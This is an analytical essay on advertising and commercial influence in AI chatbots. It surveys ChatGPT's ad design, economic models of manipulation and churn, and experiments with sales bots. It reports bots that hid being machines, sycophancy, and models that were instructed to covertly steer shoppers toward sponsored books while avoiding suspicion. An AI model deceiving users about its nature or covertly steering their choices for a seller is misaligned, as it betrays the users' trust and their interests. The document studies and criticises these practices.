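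EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a separate system chooses ChatGPT's ads, so a failure there doesn't delay the answer. That system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads. It can also draw on past chats if the user's settings allow it, but the ads aren't supposed to influence the conversation.

The engineering makes it less likely that an advertiser's bid leaks into a particular answer. It can't rule out that OpenAI trains or instructs ChatGPT in ways that happen to suit advertisers. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

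influence = P(product recommended, with the commercial intervention) − P(product recommended, without it)

If OpenAI keeps its promise, this difference is zero for every answer. But only OpenAI can run both versions of the same system. An outsider could compare answers from a plan with ads to answers from a plan without them, but the plans may also use different models.

Qiu and Mei distinguish influence on which product a chatbot names from influence on how it frames a subject, what it leads the user to do and what the user comes to want. Sponsorship labels suit only the first kind. A label can show that a meal kit is sponsored, but not that an assistant has become slightly more enthusiastic about meal kits in general.

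OpenAI also promises that advertisers never see anyone's chats. But data can leave a chatbot's website by other routes. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) typed a sensitive prompt into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the network traffic. Seventeen shared information with at least one third party, and 15 sent conversation addresses or identifiers to advertising, analytics or social media services. Three sent readable pieces of the prompts and replies to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records how visitors use a site. The test can't show what the recipients did with the data.

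In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad in ChatGPT start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. Google offers a similar chat agent inside ads, which could, for example, answer a student's questions about a university. These agents are successors to the bots that ActiveBuddy built for record labels, but they can discuss almost anything. OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's answers doesn't obviously cover what a sponsored agent writes, and users encounter the agent inside an app they trust for neutral advice.

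### Other assistants

Qiu and Mei collected the companies' official positions in May 2026. The table gives those for products other than ChatGPT.

| Product | Ads or shopping | Stated separation from answers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads based on the whole conversation | Ads sit below the answer, after a line explaining their connection to the chat |
| Google AI Overviews (summaries above search results) | Search and shopping ads | Ads appear above, below and in some countries inside the summary |
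| Meta AI | Shopping help; chats can shape ads elsewhere | Meta discloses no paid placement in the chat |
| Perplexity | Direct purchases | Advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | No ads beside chats, no advertiser influence and no unsolicited product placement |

Google is still moving toward ads in Gemini, its main chatbot. In December 2025, its head of ads, Dan Taylor, dismissed a report that Google had told advertisers to expect them. PPC Land's *Google denies Gemini ads despite advertiser briefings on 2026 rollout* quotes him as writing that there were "no current plans" for ads in the app. By April 2026, another executive had said the company was open to the idea. Late in 2026, Google advertised for an engineering director to build Gemini ads that would use clues from several messages to work out when someone might buy something. Horne (2026), in *Google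 Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, reports that Google removed the word "Ads" from the job title after journalists asked about it, but left the description unchanged. The listing required that users be able to tell which content was paid. Taylor's statement may have been accurate when he made it, since it covered only current plans.

Meta has used conversations with its assistant to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram since December 2025. When it announced the change, it gave the example of a user who chats about hiking and then sees ads for hiking boots, and it excluded sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. The ads stay out of the chat, but Meta has a reason to want users to talk about themselves, because learning what they want can improve the ads they see afterward. Meta has also trained companion characters for engagement.

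In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched animated companions for subscribers to its chatbot, Grok, including a girlfriend called Ani who becomes more affectionate the more a user talks to her. The next month, Musk told advertisers that xAI would put ads in Grok's answers, ideally for a product that solved the user's problem. Nine months later, Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of ads inside Grok.

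### Extra minutes, sales and trust

The incentives that ads create depend on how advertisers pay. When OpenAI charged by the view, longer conversations were worth more because they had room for more ads. By August 2026, OpenAI reported that most campaigns were bidding for clicks or outcomes such as sales. Two messages about running shoes may then earn a lot more than an hour of talk about a breakup, which may earn nothing. This gives the company less reason to prolong conversations and more reason to steer them toward purchases. Commissions have a similar effect, and they also give the company a reason to favor whichever shop pays the highest fee.

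Selling subscriptions alongside ads also gives a company an incentive to make its cheap plans worse. In the economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), heavy advertising can make these plans so unattractive that the company can charge its more valuable customers more. In the same model, a moderate limit on ads can make some of the cheap plans better to use, even though the company spends less on their underlying quality.

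Companies reply that they would be foolish to risk users' trust for a few more minutes or sales. OpenAI calls trust its "North Star". The argument has some force. Someone who catches an assistant recommending a worse laptop because the maker paid may stop asking it for advice, and years of subscription fees or honest ads are worth more than one sale. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of trust and that few users dismissed them, though it published no figures.

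Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the same concern and rejects ads. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from Claude's answers would reward the company for keeping people in the app, when "the most useful AI interaction might be a short one". Refusing ads is easier for a company with fewer free users to support, and is also good marketing. Companies that sell subscriptions still have an interest in return visits. Even so, Anthropic has given up a source of income that would have grown with use.

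A company's need to keep users' trust protects them only from influence they can notice. A fake discount or a blatant plug can drive customers away, but a slight change of emphasis across millions of answers may not, because nobody can see the answers users would otherwise have received. OpenAI's measures of trust would probably miss such a change. Anthropic also warned that advertising incentives tend to expand once introduced. In its first eight months, ChatGPT's advertising grew from labeled cards under answers to picture ads and sponsored agents, and OpenAI has said it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach users.

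## Economic models of when manipulating users pays

Companies argue that users' trust is worth more to them than a few extra minutes of use or a few extra sales. Whether that is true depends on how many users leave after being manipulated and whether the company finds out in time.

### What it costs to lose a user

Suppose a subscriber pays *r* dollars a month, and a fraction *c* of subscribers cancels each month. The first payment is certain, the second arrives with probability 1 − *c*, the third with probability (1 − *c*)², and so on. The expected total is the user's lifetime value:

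lifetime value = r + r(1 − c) + r(1 − c)² + … = r/c

If users pay $10 a month and 10% of them cancel each month (the churn rate), a user is worth an average of $100. This ignores interest and running costs, and assumes that churn stays constant. Suppose that a manipulative tactic raises monthly revenue per user by 10%, to $11. If it also causes one more cancellation a month per hundred users, churn rises to 11% and the gain disappears, since 11/0.11 is also 100.

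A company with loyal users can tolerate even less additional churn. If 2% of users leave each month, a rise to 2.2% cancels the gain. If 50% leave each month, churn could rise to 55% before the tactic stopped being profitable. The formula therefore predicts more manipulation in products that people soon abandon anyway.

If churn rises to 12%, lifetime value falls to about $92 and the tactic loses the company $8 per user. But a one-week test would probably make it look like a success. About 24 of every 1,000 users would leave in that week without the tactic, and about 29 would leave with it. In a small test, that difference could easily be due to chance. Even in a large one, a 10% gain in revenue looks well worth a 0.5% loss of users, because the losses have had no time to accumulate. Many users who have decided to cancel may also not leave until their renewal date. Cumulative revenue per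 original user would not fall below what the company would have earned without the tactic until the thirteenth month.

This calculation optimistically assumes that users react to the tactic at once. From 2014 to 2016, the internet radio service Pandora gave random groups of listeners different numbers of ads. Goli, Huang and colleagues followed almost 35 million listeners for 21 months in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024). 1% more ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% at the end, and the effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. A test of a month or two could have understated the loss by a factor of three. About 40% of the lost listening came from people who had stopped using Pandora by the final month.

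The extra ads also led more people to pay for the version without ads. In a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* found that the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year, so the company would have seen the full gain in subscriptions long before the full loss in listening.

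Users may react more slowly to manipulation they can't see than to an ad that interrupts a song, or they may never react. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit, but seven-day tests like Meta's might end before those people quit.

### Longer sessions that leave users worse off

A user can also stay and be worse off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person as two decision makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it, like someone reaching for another potato chip. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model counts only its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities determine what happens:

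- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2.
- *W* is what the user could have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- *q*, the span, is the probability after each item that system 2 still has something to gain from continuing.
- *p*, the moreishness, is the probability that an item makes system 1 go straight on to the next.

A session has two phases. While system 2 is still interested, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, the user gains *v* − *W* per item. After that, system 1 may keep the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs the user *W*. So, for a user who visits at all:

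session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

For example, let *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8. With no moreishness, the average session has 5 items and the user's benefit is 10. If *p* rises to 0.9, the average session grows to 14 items and the benefit shrinks to 1. At *p* = 10/11, the average session reaches 15 items and the benefit is zero. If *p* rises any further, system 2 expects to lose by visiting, and the user quits "cold turkey". If a company can change only moreishness, the version with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit.

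Better content also lengthens sessions, so a company can't tell from session length alone which kind of change it has made. In the same example, raising *q* to 0.9 with no moreishness gives sessions of 10 items and a benefit of 20. Leaving *q* at 0.8 and raising *p* to 5/6 also gives 10 items, but a benefit of only 5.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer while offering less value per item. A long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done is an example of the second case, and an assistant that spreads a simple answer over six messages would be another. Engagement is a good guide to benefit if nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

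The company in this model wants to make users happy, but it can see only what they do, so it treats long sessions as a sign of satisfaction, much as XiaoIce's designers did. Like Carroll and colleagues, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they want to spend. In the example with *p* = 0.9, people want 5 items but stay for 14. A company could also check whether satisfaction falls as sessions get longer. A fall would suggest that moreishness accounts for much of the time users spend.

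The model assumes that users can predict how much they will benefit from a visit on average, so they never keep returning to something that makes them worse off overall. Real people may overestimate what they will get from the next conversation. The model also leaves out how past use can change what a person wants later, which is an important part of addiction.

### Hidden charges and naive buyers

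*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why a company may have no incentive to expose a rival's manipulative product. Competition may therefore fail to limit manipulation, even though a company might be expected to expose such a product to win its rival's customers.

Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide. Guests don't think about extras when they book, but then spend $20 on parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the price of the room down to $80. A rival could charge $100, make the extras free and warn everybody about the first hotel's fees. But a guest who hears the warning can book the $80 room anyway and avoid the extras, by bringing a cell phone, for example. If she puts the inconvenience at $10, the stay costs her $90 in all. The warning helps her and hurts the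 first hotel, but it doesn't bring the rival any business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

If some guests are careful from the start, hidden charges survive as long as

share of naive buyers > cost of avoiding the extra ÷ highest price the seller can charge for it

Here the threshold is 10/20, or half. If 60% of guests are naive, a competitive hotel charges $88 for the room. Naive guests pay $108, while careful ones face a total cost of $98, so they still prefer this hotel to an honest one at $100. If only 40% are naive, the room has to cost $92. Careful guests would then face a total cost of $102, so the honest hotel can win them over.

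The coins in companion apps fit this model fairly well. A careful user can collect the free daily coins and never buy any, while less careful users pay for the service. A rival that charges an honest flat fee may struggle to attract either group.

Hidden charges are less stable if buyers learn to avoid them. Suppose buyers face the same charge twelve times. If naive buyers pay it nine times before they learn, the threshold share of naive buyers in the hotel example rises from a half to two-thirds. If they learn after three payments, no share is large enough. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they have been with a bank. But new customers keep arriving, people forget, and companies invent new charges.

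The model also assumes that a hotel can't tell careful guests from naive ones, which is why the careful ones get a cheap room. A chatbot might be able to tell the two groups apart by what they write. It could then save its worst offers for the people most likely to accept them, and careful users would lose their discount.

### Effort goes where the rewards are

Companies have to decide what to reward when they pay a product team or train a chatbot. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

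In one of their results, a homeowner hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. The contractor has limited attention and is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. If the homeowner offers any bonus for finishing on time, the contractor puts all his effort into speed, because only time spent on speed earns him more. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee with no bonus, even though the homeowner cares about delays.

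A chatbot company can easily measure messages and sales, but not whether users are better off. A language model doesn't get tired like a contractor, but its goals can still conflict, because a reply can't both let someone go to bed and keep them talking. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, tasks can also support each other, so rewarding the measured one can improve the other. For example, correcting wrong answers probably helps users and increases retention. Rewarding retention is presumably more dangerous once a company has made the easy improvements and the remaining ways to raise it harm users.

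When a company can't measure what it cares about, it can weaken the reward for what it does measure or directly restrict the competing activity, as XiaoIce's 30-minute timeout did.

### Why honesty can pay

The classic counterargument is that the threat of losing future sales can keep even unscrupulous firms honest. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) assumes that no court enforces promises and that buyers can't judge quality until they have paid. But they find out afterward and tell everyone else, so a firm that cheats once loses all its future sales of supposedly high-quality goods. It stays honest if those sales are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. At an interest rate of 5% per purchase period, cheating pays only if it earns more than 21 times the honest profit for one period, which few tactics do.

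Firms stay honest only if honesty is profitable. If competition has pushed prices down until honest firms earn nothing, a firm has nothing to lose and will always cheat. Customers therefore have to pay somewhat more than the lowest possible price to get reliable quality. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI services whose users can't see how carefully the provider checks its output. Competition lowers the price of these services only to the point where the provider still has enough reason to check.

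This suggests that a large AI company with years of profits ahead of it has much more to lose than one of the hundreds of small companion apps. A small developer may also be able to close an app and open another under a new name, which Klein and Leffler rule out. They also note that cheating becomes more tempting when uninformed buyers keep arriving or earlier buyers forget.

Google's experience supports the case for restraint. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) compared people who had seen a new version of Google's search ads for months with people who saw the same version for only a day. Any difference had to come from what the first group had learned. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the research paper behind their article, found that people who had seen poor ads became less willing to click on later ones. Google cut the number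 of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and its business benefited. All three authors worked in Google's search ads group, but the result is still notable because it gave the company a reason to show fewer ads.

There is also evidence that users don't want endless flattery from chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Some first chatted with an ordinary bot, and others with a bot instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic bot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, they found no trend toward more sycophancy over time.

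But the ordinary bot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for what the user was leaning toward than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to the amount of validation users like best, which would give companies no reason to add more and little reason to remove any. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) argues that developers lack incentives to curb sycophancy because it encourages people to adopt and use their products. Both claims can be true. The experiment is also weak evidence about lonely people who talk to an AI companion every night.

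*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed posts in which many people described ChatGPT's sycophancy as a deliberate business decision to keep them engaged. But some of them tried to work around it with custom settings instead of leaving, so a company doesn't always lose the customers who notice.

Easy switching could still protect users if companies want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) models providers that each try to steer users toward the actions the provider prefers, but must commit to a way of conversing before users choose among them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that competition can give users nearly the best possible outcome even if no single provider shares their interests. The main condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' interests comes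 close to the user's. That is plausible for shopping advice, where one company may favor a product that another has no reason to push. It is less plausible for companion apps if all of them gain from longer conversations, because no mix of those interests favors ending a conversation when that would be better for the user.

Reputation can encourage sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), users check an answer more often when it surprises them. A company whose model is less precise than advertised can therefore move answers toward what users already believe to avoid being caught. More of the model's answers become sycophantic as its advertised precision rises. The sycophancy disappears as the model's real precision approaches the advertised level.

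### Conditions that favor each side

Together, these models and experiments suggest when each side should be right.

| | Manipulation should pay if | Restraint should pay if |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Users can't see the influence | Users find out and tell others |
| Switching | Leaving means losing a character, a chat history or a balance of coins | A good alternative is easy to move to |
| Normal churn | Most users soon leave anyway | Users usually stay for years |
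| Future profit | The company earns little from treating customers honestly | Honest customers bring in steady profits |
| Buyers | Many are naive, and new ones keep arriving | Most expect the charges or learn quickly |
| Measurement | Tests last days and reward engagement | Tests last a year or more and measure benefit separately |
| Rivals | All of them gain from the same tactic | Their interests differ |

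The row on churn needs careful reading because users stay for different reasons. Manipulation puts many years of payments at risk when users stay because they like the product. But if they stay because leaving would mean giving up a character they have talked to every day for a year, churn may be low and barely rise when the company starts to manipulate them. The lifetime value formula gives both groups the same value, but the company can take far more from the second group before they leave.

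## Field experiments with sales chatbots

Economic models have to assume how customers will react to a seller, but several companies have measured it by randomly assigning real customers to a chatbot, a human or no seller. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in purchases between large groups almost certainly comes from the seller.

### Loan offers by phone

In the best-known of these experiments, a financial services company phoned more than 6,200 customers with offers to renew their loans. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, compared six groups. Proficient workers called one group and inexperienced workers called another. A bot called the other four, and revealed that it was a machine before the conversation, after it, after the customer had decided, or never.

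The bot that never disclosed it was a bot sold as much as the proficient workers and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. The calls were highly structured, which suited a machine. When the bot disclosed what it was at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, had much shorter calls, and considered the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute this to prejudice, because the same bot did as well as proficient workers when customers didn't know what it was. *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset* (Sisodiya, 2025), a student's analysis of the experiment, explains that the customers' opinions came from surveys after the calls. Software that analyzed the recordings rated the undisclosed bot's knowledge and empathy as highly as the proficient workers'.

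This explanation is plausible but less certain than the fall in sales, because the researchers randomized the disclosure but not customers' opinions of the bot. Customers who hung up after a few seconds had little chance to judge the bot's knowledge, so the short calls may partly explain the low ratings.

Purchases fell much less when the bot revealed itself later. Customers who had used other AI products also reacted less badly to early disclosure. Luo and colleagues present late disclosure as a way for companies to limit their losses, but it works partly because a customer who learns the truth after renewing her loan can't take it into account. Disclosure between the conversation and the decision is more defensible, since she can still refuse.

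Customers knew that they were getting a sales call but not that the caller was a bot, so the bot was only partly covert in Carroll and colleagues' sense. Knowing that it was a bot would have changed most buyers' decisions, but it is unclear whether hiding this harmed them. In INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), Luo argued that bots benefit consumers because companies can pass on labor savings as lower prices. The sales figures can't confirm this, and renewing a loan helps some borrowers and hurts others.

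### Truck drivers and a bot that says "um"

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) found a much smaller effect in a later experiment with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that finds loads for truck drivers. The platform's voice bot phoned 11,000 drivers to ask whether they could take a particular load. Some drivers heard the standard bot, which called itself a dispatcher. Others heard a version that disclosed that it was a bot, used interjections such as "super" or fillers such as "um", or combined several of these features.

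About 85% of drivers responded to the standard bot, and roughly 35% showed interest in accepting the load. The table shows percentage-point changes from those levels, taken from the online appendix by Xu and colleagues.

| Change to the standard bot | Drivers who responded | Drivers interested in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (could be chance) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
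| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (could be chance) | +15.0 |

Disclosure made drivers more likely to hang up, but it had no detectable effect on how many were interested in the load. Given the margin of error, a fall in interest of more than about 2.5 points is unlikely. Perhaps most of the drivers who hung up would have turned the load down anyway.

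The results of the two experiments differ even more than their headline figures, because those figures measure different outcomes. Purchases fell by 79.7% in one experiment, while the 11-point fall in the truck experiment was in the share of people willing to talk. The closest outcome to a purchase in the truck experiment was interest in the load, which didn't measurably fall.

One likely reason is that a loan costs the customer money, whereas a load earns the driver money. The driver also had to trust the bot with very little, because a person would call later to negotiate the price. The disclosure was mild, too, and some drivers may have missed it. In a sample call, the bot introduces itself as "an AI customer service" and then, in its next turn, as the dispatcher. The drivers may also have been more used to automated calls than the loan customers were, and Luo and colleagues found that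 experience with AI softens the reaction. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which reason matters most, but they do show that the 79.7% drop is not a general effect of disclosure.

UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* concludes that companies can be honest and still do well if their bots sound human. This is right about interest in the load, which rose by a similar amount with and without disclosure, but too optimistic about responses. The human-sounding bot's response rate was about 5.5 points lower when it disclosed that it was a bot, so a company that cares only about responses still gains by not disclosing it.

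YunYou adopted the human-sounding voice. In a before-and-after comparison of 572 drivers, responses rose by about 7 points and interest by about 12, although other things may have changed in the meantime. The voice also drew more information out of drivers. In one sample call, a driver says he no longer drives the route, and the bot asks where his truck is. It then asks three more questions useful to a dispatcher: whether the truck is empty, where it is going and when it will arrive. The "Huh" before each of these three questions serves only to make the program sound like a person.

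### When customers think they are talking to a person

A chatbot that sounds human can also make customers warier. *Estimating the Impact of “Humanizing” Customer Service Chatbots* describes an experiment at an American clothing retailer whose bot bought used clothes from customers. The researchers randomly gave the bot humor, delays before its replies or a stronger social presence. A more human-like bot completed more transactions, but customers became more sensitive to how much it offered. The researchers suggest that people started to judge whether the offer was fair, as they would when bargaining with a person.

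Customers' suspicion of bots can also hurt human agents. In *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied 138 human customer service agents over a year and more than 250,000 conversations. A program suggested replies to the agents, who then answered 22% faster and wrote more empathetic messages, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. But customers who had just dealt with a bot sometimes mistook a fast human agent for another bot, and in those cases slower replies improved their mood. This supports the idea that people react to what they believe they are talking to, as well as to the quality of the answers.

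Some of the conversations in the experiment were about keeping customers, although it didn't test a sales bot. When people wanted to cancel a subscription, the program helped agents find out why and suggest alternatives, and the customers' mood improved notably. That is good for the company, and perhaps for customers who wanted a cheaper plan, but it doesn't show that people who still wanted to cancel could do so easily. The program hardly helped with repeat complaints about problems such as late deliveries, since a kinder message didn't fix the delivery.

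A company that hides a bot also takes a risk that sales figures from a single call don't measure. In experiments described in *The reputational and ethical consequences of deceptive chatbot use*, prospective customers judged an organization less ethical if it didn't disclose its chatbot, and employees were more inclined to leave if their employer made them take part in the deception. As in the economic models of reputation, this risk restrains only companies that expect customers or employees to find out and care.

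### Language models in online shops

The phone bots followed a narrow script. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested a language model that could answer shoppers' own questions in many languages. In September and October 2023, 44,614 shoppers who asked for help before buying on one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms got either the bot or an automatic message saying no service was available. Other comparisons included human agents and a bot that passed unresolved questions to them.

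| Comparison | Change in sales | Change in conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Bot instead of no service | +16.3% | +21.7% |
| Bot instead of human agents | +3.7% (could be chance) | −1.0% (could be chance) |
| Bot with human backup instead of no service | +25.0% | +29.0% |
| Bot with human backup instead of human agents | +11.5% (weak evidence) | +4.8% (could be chance) |

Most of the gain came from shoppers getting any answer at all. About 6 in 100 bought something when they got no answer, and between 7 and 8 in 100 did when either the bot or a person answered. The message about unavailable service may have annoyed shoppers and put them off buying, which would exaggerate the bot's effect. The comparison with human agents avoids this problem but is imprecise, since the results are compatible with the bot selling anywhere from about 6% less than people to 14% more.

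A much larger trial comes from a company that sells such bots. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) randomized 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites from May to September 2026. Some visitors saw no sales bot, while others could chat with either Javo, a model trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the same chat window. Both bots introduced themselves as AI. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got human sales staff instead.

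Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with no bot. Among visitors who started a chat during staffed hours, 11.26% of those who chatted with Javo and 11.20% of those who chatted with human staff went on to buy, book or become a sales lead. Javo cost 6 cents per conversation and the staff cost $3.40. If these results hold up, a bot can disclose that it is a machine and still sell as well as a person for much less money. They don't show how disclosure affected sales, because no group got an undisclosed bot.

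Tannenbaum runs the company behind Javo, and the study had no independent statistical review. The paper also leaves an odd result unexplained. Javo earned 10% more per visitor than no bot but 16.9% more than GPT-5.2, which implies that GPT-5.2 earned about 6% less than no bot. Only about 8% of visitors wrote to GPT-5.2, and its greeting was the same as Javo's, so its conversations would have to have lost a lot of business to cause that drop. The paper gives two different limits, 10% and 7%, for how far Javo could fall behind human staff and still count as their equal, although the result passes either one.

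### Help or pressure

A chatbot can increase sales by giving useful answers, by pressuring shoppers or by doing both. Fang and colleagues couldn't tell which happened because the platform withheld the conversations to protect confidentiality and privacy. Some of their results suggest that useful answers increased sales. The bot led more people to buy but didn't make buyers spend more, so there is no sign of successful upselling. In a separate experiment on the same platform, the company added AI-written product descriptions. Sales rose by 6.5% for products that previously had little or no text but didn't change significantly for those that already had enough. This is consistent with shoppers lacking information, though a chatbot, unlike a product page, can press them for an answer.

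The bot increased sales most among shoppers who had bought little on the platform before. Fang and colleagues suggest this is because these shoppers have more trouble finding and judging products. But inexperienced shoppers may also be easier to persuade, as in economic models where companies profit from naive buyers, and either explanation would fit the same sales figures.

Returns and complaints give a rough check on whether buyers regretted their purchases. Fang and colleagues tracked returns for a year and found no significant change with the chatbot, and weak evidence that its customers left slightly better reviews. In Tannenbaum's trial, customers returned 4.0% of Javo's orders, compared with 4.1% without a bot, and complaints were also slightly rarer. These results offer some reassurance about misleading descriptions and products that don't work, but they are less informative about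 whether people bought things they didn't need. Many shoppers won't return a cheap item across a border, and someone who kept an unnecessary purchase would count as satisfied.

Tannenbaum's company could also read the conversations. Human auditors found banned pressure tactics in 0.01% of Javo's messages and 0.05% of GPT-5.2's. These tactics included false scarcity, false urgency, invented reviews and making customers feel guilty for declining. The chat software filtered both bots' messages for such tactics before visitors saw them, so the low rates don't show how the models would behave without the filter. Flattery was not on the list of banned tactics, so a bot that flattered customers could have passed this audit.

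Javo's training gives some idea of how much honesty might reduce a chatbot's sales. The company rewarded the kinds of messages that had preceded signs of progress toward a sale, and separately trained the model not to invent discounts or claims. A version without the second kind of training scored 7.13 out of 10 on a sales test with simulated customers, compared with 7.01 for the full version, a difference small enough to be chance. On a separate test of following a store's rules and completing customers' requests, the version without that training succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 73% for the full version.

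Javo asked what customers needed before recommending anything in 82% of its conversations, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2. It also proposed a concrete next step, such as adding an item to the cart, more often (88% versus 68%). Asking about needs probably helps buyers, while pushing them toward the checkout mainly helps the shop. Since Javo did more of both, the trial can't show which produced the extra sales. Tannenbaum (2026) acknowledges in *ChatGPT Can't Sell* that the study doesn't identify the cause.

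That paper also includes a test with five invented shopping problems. When Tannenbaum told a small OpenAI model to act as a sales representative, it proposed a concrete next step in all five cases, compared with two when it acted as an ordinary assistant. It clearly picked the right product in three cases in both roles. Five cases prove very little, but researchers could use the same method in a larger trial with real customers, randomly giving some a bot that only answers questions and others a bot that also pushes for the sale. Months later, they could ask both groups whether they were glad they bought.

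## Laboratory experiments on chatbots that steer shoppers

The field experiments couldn't separate the effects of helping customers from those of pressuring them. Researchers can isolate the pressure by randomly choosing which products the bot promotes, because any added preference for those products then comes from the selling, not their quality. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did this with e-books in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026).

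The 2,012 participants were Americans who regularly read e-books. Each browsed a catalog of 5,495 well-reviewed Kindle titles and picked one, expecting to receive it after the study. The software secretly assigned sponsored status at random to one in five of the books it showed, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

### Placement did little, persuasion did a lot

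About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Another was a chat assistant that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the catalog description under each. A third had an assistant that looked the same but wrote the descriptions itself and was instructed to "strongly nudge" people toward the sponsored book.

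The researchers then varied the persuasive assistant in two ways. For one group they added a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and put a "Sponsored" label on those books. For another they told the assistant to be subtle and avoid raising suspicion. Every chat ran on one of five leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and one model each from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

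| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuasion with orders to be subtle | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Moving the sponsored books from a search page to a chat window made a difference of 4.4 points, which could be chance. Letting the model argue for them added another 34 points. The seller therefore gained little from the conversation itself and much more from control over how the books were described.

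This lends some support to OpenAI's choice to put ads below ChatGPT's answers rather than in them, since that design is closer to the weak chat version. The Sponsored Agents OpenAI has been testing are closer to the labeled persuader, which sold a sponsored book to more than half its customers.

The subtle assistant was less effective for the seller, gaining 21 points over the 20% expected by chance, while the persuasive assistant gained 41. Both were told never to mention sponsorship or their own intent, but the persuasive one was free to be pushy. A company might still accept the smaller gain, because influence that nobody notices can't hurt its reputation, and only 14.6% of the subtle assistant's customers reported any bias, not measurably more than in the two versions without persuasion.

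Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models and concluded that current models in general can steer shoppers. But only about 80 people used each model in each version of the experiment, so it could easily have missed real differences. When the models could persuade freely, all five clearly beat chance, with success rates from 48% for GPT-5.2 to 68% for Claude Opus 4.5. When told to be subtle, DeepSeek succeeded 29% of the time, which is compatible with no steering.

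### How many people noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favored, and their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Those who said no scored zero.

With the ordinary persuader, 22.3% of people reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the 17.9% in the table. Most people who became suspicious knew which book to suspect, so the score is low almost entirely because the others never became suspicious. On the search page, 11.7% reported bias, but they did hardly better than guessing when they named the books. If roughly one person in ten reports bias whatever happens, the persuader made only about one more in ten suspicious.

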